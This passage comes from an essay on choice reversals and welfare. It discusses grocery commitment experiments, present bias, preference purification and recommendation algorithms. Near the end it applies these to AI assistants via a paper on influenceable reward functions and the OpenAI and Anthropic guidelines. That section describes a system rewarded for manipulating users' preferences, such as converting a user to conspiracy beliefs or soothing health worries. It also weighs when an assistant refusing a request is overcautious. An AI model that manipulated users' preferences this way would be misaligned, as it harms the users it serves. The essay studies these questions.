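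Sadoff and colleagues infer that people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them, which would make them naifs in O'Donoghue and Rabin's terms. But a shopper who exchanged her carrots for crisps and was glad of it also has a reason to refuse to commit to choices made in advance. The exchange was a mistake under the first explanation but not the second, so her refusal alone can't show which is right.

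Accepting commitment doesn't prove that someone has a problem either. In Chicago, the researchers phoned to ask whether they should bring extra items, and some people may have said no to save the researchers trouble. The Los Angeles script made clear that either answer was no trouble, and 78% of people accepted commitment there, compared with 33% in Chicago. But the wording may not explain the difference, because people in Los Angeles answered just after placing their orders and those in Chicago a few days before delivery.

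Several earlier studies found that people who reverse their choices are slightly more likely to want commitment. In one experiment on unpleasant work, reversals explained only about 5% of the variation in who wanted commitment. A study of gym attendance found a pattern closer to the grocery result, with commitment appealing more to people who already exercised regularly. In the Bavarian canteen, commitment also appealed to students who seemed to need it less.

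Offering commitment therefore changes little. It could have affected only 87 of the 474 orders, those of shoppers who changed an order and later accepted commitment. Sadoff and colleagues predict that the offer would increase the fruit and vegetables people received by about 1%.

### Three standards for one basket

A store could go further and make every order final. To find out who would gain, Sadoff and colleagues estimated how much each shopper valued four features of a food: whether it was a fruit or vegetable, and how much fat, carbohydrate and protein it contained. They made one estimate from her advance choices, another from her immediate choices, and a third from only her consistent choices, meaning the foods she chose both times or left out both times. They then used each estimate to score both of her baskets.

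The median change to an order left the shopper worse off by 4.4% of her basket's value if judged by advance choices, but better off by 5.5% if judged by immediate choices. The table shows what would happen if nobody could change an order.

| Standard | Orders with a better result | Orders with a worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Advance choices | 28.7% | 14.1% |
| Immediate choices | 14.8% | 28.1% |
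| Consistent choices | 21.5% | 21.3% |

The remaining 57% of orders would be unaffected, because shoppers didn't change them.

Holding people to their orders could harm some of them, even by the standard of those same orders, because the model allows for slips. If someone orders nine kinds of produce and a bag of crisps, and then swaps the crisps for grapes, the model treats the swap as a correction.

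The standards conflict less often than the table suggests. Of the 203 changed orders, 69 were worse by both the advance and the immediate standard, and 66 were better by both. The standards conflict on only the other 68, which the consistent choices split 34 to 34. Even so, whether the policy helps about twice as many people as it harms, or the reverse, depends on which standard an economist picks.

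These estimates are rough, since each is based on one person's picks from 20 foods. For 29 of the changed orders, the model used the shopper's own advance choices to value the original basket and got a negative number, which makes little sense because the food was free and she had asked for it.

Sadoff and colleagues also consider making orders final only in the 102 cases where the consistent choices imply that the change did harm. This policy would harm one order and improve 101 by the advance standard, and harm 33 and improve 69 by the immediate standard. Those results are much better, but the researchers identified the 102 cases from the exchanges that the policy would have prevented, so a store would have to predict them.

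### The case for the plan

Many economists side with the advance choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a present-biased person's welfare by her long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1. In Read and van Leeuwen's imaginary pair, the should option is then worth 225 units and the want option 200, so someone who switches to the want option loses 25 units by this measure, although she gains 25 by her own valuation in the moment.

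The case for the long-run standard rests on two premises. The first is that the person herself agrees with the plan most of the time. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the film subscriber wants to watch the documentary on Saturday. She disagrees only on Saturday evening, and even then she would pick a documentary for the following Saturday. The second premise is that pleasure doesn't matter more just because it is happening now. If both premises are true, her choice on Saturday is a mistake, and the plan shows what is good for her.

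Her earlier selves agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because none of them has to sit through the documentary. We would not think a person especially wise for asking someone else to show restraint that she would not show herself. Sadoff and colleagues call the preference for the long-run standard "simply tradition" and think the short-run standard deserves attention too.

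The argument also assumes that present bias caused the reversal. If someone merely planned more variety than she turned out to want, her immediate choice is the better guide, and the long-run standard gives no reason to overrule it.

In *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh mention two other ways philosophers have proposed to find a person's real preference. Robert Nozick thought it was the preference she holds most of the time, and Jon Elster thought it belonged to the self that can act strategically against the other, such as by locking the biscuits away. Both tests usually favour the plan, but not always. For example, if a smoker craves cigarettes all day and wants to quit only at bedtime, her real preference by Nozick's test is to keep smoking.

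### Counting only choices that never conflict

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count both choices by default, because they treat choices as the evidence about welfare and think an economist needs a good reason to ignore any of them. In their approach, an economist may say that one option is better for a person than another only if none of her relevant choices contradicts that ranking.

Sadoff and colleagues illustrate the approach with four foods, a, b, c and d. A shopper must pick two of them. She first orders a and c, then exchanges c for d. She chose a over b both times, so a is better for her than b. But her choices don't show whether c is better for her than d.

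Under the β–δ model, Bernheim and Rangel's approach therefore ranks only the pairs of options for which the choice made in advance and the choice made in the moment agree. It gives no answer for the pairs where they differ, which are the only ones that require deciding which choice should count.

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to set aside choices a person made by mistake, for instance because she misunderstood the options. That would settle some cases, but the subscriber understands both films on Saturday. To set her choice aside, an economist would have to count temptation itself as a kind of mistake, which is the point in dispute.

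Sadoff and colleagues instead use the shopper's undisputed choices to judge the disputed ones. If her undisputed choices show that she values fruit, they infer that she is better off with a piece of fruit than a bag of crisps when that choice is disputed. This assumes that she cares about the same features in both kinds of choice. She may instead have firm preferences about apples and ice cream and be undecided about everything else.

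### Whether there is a true preference to find

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized the search for true preferences in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that economists who treat reversals as errors picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assume that correcting the faults would reveal consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues see no evidence in psychology that it would.

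They discuss a cafeteria customer who takes whichever dessert, cake or fruit, is at the front of the display. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still feel more like having cake when he sees the cake first. That isn't an error of reasoning, so correcting his errors won't reveal which dessert he really prefers.

The film subscriber may be in the same position. She knows what both films are like, and on Saturday she cares more about that evening than she did on Wednesday. An economist who sets her β to 1 is making a judgment, perhaps a sensible one, about how people ought to weigh the present, rather than discovering something about her mind.

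A defender of the plan could accept all this and appeal to the subscriber's own view. If she asks a friend to hide the action film, she has sided with her plan, and we need not assume that she has a perfectly rational inner self. But such evidence is often missing when it matters. In the grocery experiment, most people who changed their orders did not ask anyone to stop them from doing it again.

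Sugden instead judges an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. A store should let shoppers exchange their food by this standard. But more opportunity isn't always welcome. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, merely having chocolate in the room makes a person worse off, and more than half of the grocery shoppers turned down a free chance to change their minds. Letting people refuse options partly answers this objection, but someone who doesn't foresee her own lapses won't refuse the options that tempt her.

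### Regret and personal goals

Although people feel regret after the temptation has passed, it may not be a fair way to judge between the two choices, because it changes with time. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that the longer ago people had chosen work over pleasure, the more they regretted it. Guilt about indulgence faded over time, while the sense of having missed out grew.

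A longer view may not always favour the should option. Someone may plan a week ahead to spend the holiday studying, then wish several years later that she had gone to the beach.

Yet regrets about the distant past are also biased, because a person may vividly imagine the trip she missed while taking for granted the degree she earned by staying at home. The finding also applies better to holidays than to snacks, since few people will still regret choosing an apple years later.

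Vosgerau and colleagues object to how researchers label the options. They reviewed 291 experiments on self-control and food from 125 articles. In 96% of the experiments, the researchers treated pleasurable food as a failure of self-control, healthy food as a success, or both. In about two-thirds, they assumed that participants ranked health above taste as a long-term goal.

To test whether ordinary people see it that way, Vosgerau and colleagues asked 413 participants about a man choosing dessert in a restaurant. Some read that he chose chocolate cake, and others that he chose fruit salad. Of those who read about the cake, 61.5% said he would not see his choice as a failure of self-control, compared with 85.2% of those who read about the fruit salad.

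Participants knew nothing about the man's goals, and many would presumably have answered differently if he had been on a diet. This supports the argument because, according to Vosgerau and colleagues, a self-control failure is a choice that goes against a person's own more important long-term goal and that she expects to regret. Regret alone isn't enough, since someone who tries a new ice cream flavour and wishes she had stuck to pistachio has only been unlucky.

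Choosing the healthier food doesn't guarantee restraint either. In *Dynamics of self-control during choice and post-choice consumption quantity*, Oh and Mukhopadhyay (2024) found that when participants were distracted, those who don't usually restrict their diet ate more of a healthy food after choosing it than habitual dieters did. Choosing the healthy food seems to have satisfied the non-dieters' wish to be good, so they stopped paying attention to how much they ate.

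The grocery experiment also shows that the "should" and "want" labels are imprecise, because many people were choosing between two foods they enjoyed. Shoppers in Los Angeles rated how often they should eat each food and how much they liked eating it. Fruit and vegetables scored higher on how often they should be eaten, but they also scored higher on liking once the model accounted for fat, carbohydrate and protein.

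When the should option is defined by long-term benefit, it isn't necessarily what the person has resolved to do. Watching the documentary may do the subscriber more good in the long run, but if she has no wish to learn history, watching the action film doesn't go against her goals.

Asking people about their goals is better than guessing, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A person states her goals at a particular time, often when she doesn't have to give anything up to act on them, so a stated goal can be doubted for many of the same reasons as an advance choice. She may also have two serious goals, such as eating well and enjoying dinner with friends, and not know which is more important.

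### Recommending what people would ideally choose

Most of this argument concerns food, but one experiment tested it on recommendation algorithms. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta and colleagues (2023) built systems that made personalised recommendations in real time. Some were tailored to a person's actual preferences and others to their ideal preferences, meaning what they would like to prefer. The researchers compared the two kinds in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people.

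People clicked somewhat less on recommendations that matched their ideals, but they felt better off and were more likely to say their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service.

The choice of measure explains part of this. Asking people whether their time was well spent invites them to judge by their ideals, just as counting clicks favours whatever attracts them immediately. Willingness to pay is more neutral, because people could have valued either kind of recommendation more highly. The willingness-to-pay result suggests that most users did not feel lectured by the recommendations.

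The target in this experiment was each person's own ideal, not an expert's opinion of what was good for her. Other proposals mix the two. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that developers could shift algorithms from wants towards shoulds by observing behaviour over longer periods, which still relies on the user's own conduct. It also suggests training them on people who make better decisions, such as safer drivers, or who are in a desirable state, such as happier users. Somebody then has to decide whose decisions are better, and a user who disagrees may get recommendations based on a life she doesn't want.

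### When a user gives two instructions

An AI assistant also receives instructions, which can conflict over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food.

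Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give such a system. One scores everything by the user's initial preferences, which is close to letting the advance choice decide. But this can hold people to views they have outgrown. In their hypothetical example, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy habits of thought because he endorsed them at the start.

Another objective scores each moment by what the user prefers at that moment, which is close to following immediate choices. This can reward a system for changing the user's preferences. In the paper's example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and after that each one scores 100. Over three steps the total is 100, so the system does best by converting him. Similarly, Alice's assistant might learn that soothing her worries about her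 health is easier than helping her eat well.

Present bias alone doesn't involve this kind of change. If Alice is only tempted, she will probably want healthy food again tomorrow, whether or not she gets her burger tonight. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained on her immediate choices could also cause her to gradually lose her goal of eating healthily, so that she no longer regrets the burgers.

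Carroll and colleagues' own proposal resembles Bernheim and Rangel's. The system acts only in ways that every possible version of the user would consider at least as good as not having the system. This rules out converting Bob, but when the versions disagree strongly enough, it can also stop the system from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical.

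### What developers tell their models

Developers can't wait for a perfect objective, because their systems already get requests like Alice's. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Under the new version, an instruction is still ordinarily the clearest sign of what someone values.

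Two of the five core values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec bear on should-want conflicts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". The other is supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how models should use earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what a person wants.

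These values don't by themselves settle the homework case, because giving hints strengthens the student's ability to understand, while giving the solution respects her ability to choose. Alice gave both instructions, and the model should consider the older one as part of the context.

Worked examples could show how to balance such considerations, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also finds the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

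In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and warns that technology can easily serve immediate interests at the expense of long-term flourishing. But it also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

The constitution's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. This test is close to Vosgerau and colleagues' view because it depends on the user's own goal, not on a general belief that learning is better than getting answers.

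OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore probably agree that a model should usually give a student the solution she asks for if she has said nothing about wanting to learn, and that it has a reason to offer hints if she has asked for help with learning. They differ more in emphasis, since Anthropic names long-term interests as something for the model to weigh, while OpenAI puts more stress on people's intentions and their ability to act for themselves.

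Reflection can be an unreliable test, because the system may influence what a person endorses. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that AI systems should shape people's preferences only in ways those people would endorse on reflection, among other conditions. But it also reviews evidence that people form preferences partly by using technology, and even by answering questions about what they prefer. If Alice's assistant has spent a year telling her not to worry about her health, she may calmly endorse the burger. Her endorsement would be more informative if she gave it before the assistant had influenced her, or after hearing a good case for the other side.

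### Paternalism and the exploitation of impulse

Critics could call a system paternalistic if it follows people's advance choices, or accuse it of exploiting their impulses if it follows their immediate ones. How serious each criticism is depends on where the choice came from.

Holding someone to her own plan is the mildest form of paternalism, but it can still leave her worse off. If the grocery store had made orders final, between 14% and 28% of orders would have turned out worse for the shopper, depending on the standard. Most training comparisons, however, come from annotators rather than from the user's own plans. The argument for the long-run view assumes that the same person made the plan and lapsed from it. An annotator who prefers hints has made no plan for the student, so her judgement lacks the authority of the student's own advance choice. It may still be good advice, but the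 reason to follow it would have to be that annotators know what helps students.

A shop that sells crisps to someone who asks for them isn't exploiting her, even if the crisps are tempting. The charge of exploitation has more force when a company profits from choices its customers would rather not make and designs its product to produce more of them. Kleinberg and colleagues model how this could happen on a platform that maximises session length. A chatbot that solves a homework problem on request doesn't fit this description, but it would if its developer rewarded answers for making students more dependent on it.

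The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a user can correct them. A student who gets hints can ask again for the solution, and she loses only a minute if the chatbot then complies. But if she gets the solution first, she can't unsee it, and she may never notice what she failed to learn. This is a reason to try hints first with someone who has said she wants to learn, but a poor reason to make everyone ask twice, because the lost minutes add up and people who find a chatbot tiresome can switch to one that gives them the solution at once.

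If a user has stated no goal, her request should normally stand, because she knows more about her evening than an annotator does and the evidence that people regret such choices is thin. Her own earlier plan is a stronger reason to refuse her if it covers the kind of thing she is asking for, and it is strongest if she foresaw the lapse. Alice asked the assistant to help her eat better by refusing her later, and it fails to do so if it gives in the first time she asks for a burger.

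But an assistant that refuses forever would give a sentence she once typed more weight than anything she has learned since. One compromise would be to let her cancel the rule at any time, with effect from the next day. She would then be cancelling the rule in advance, just as she set it, so temptation would have less influence on her decision. The drawback is that the rule would still apply on evenings when she has a good reason to want the burger, such as a friend's birthday, because the assistant can't tell those evenings from the others.
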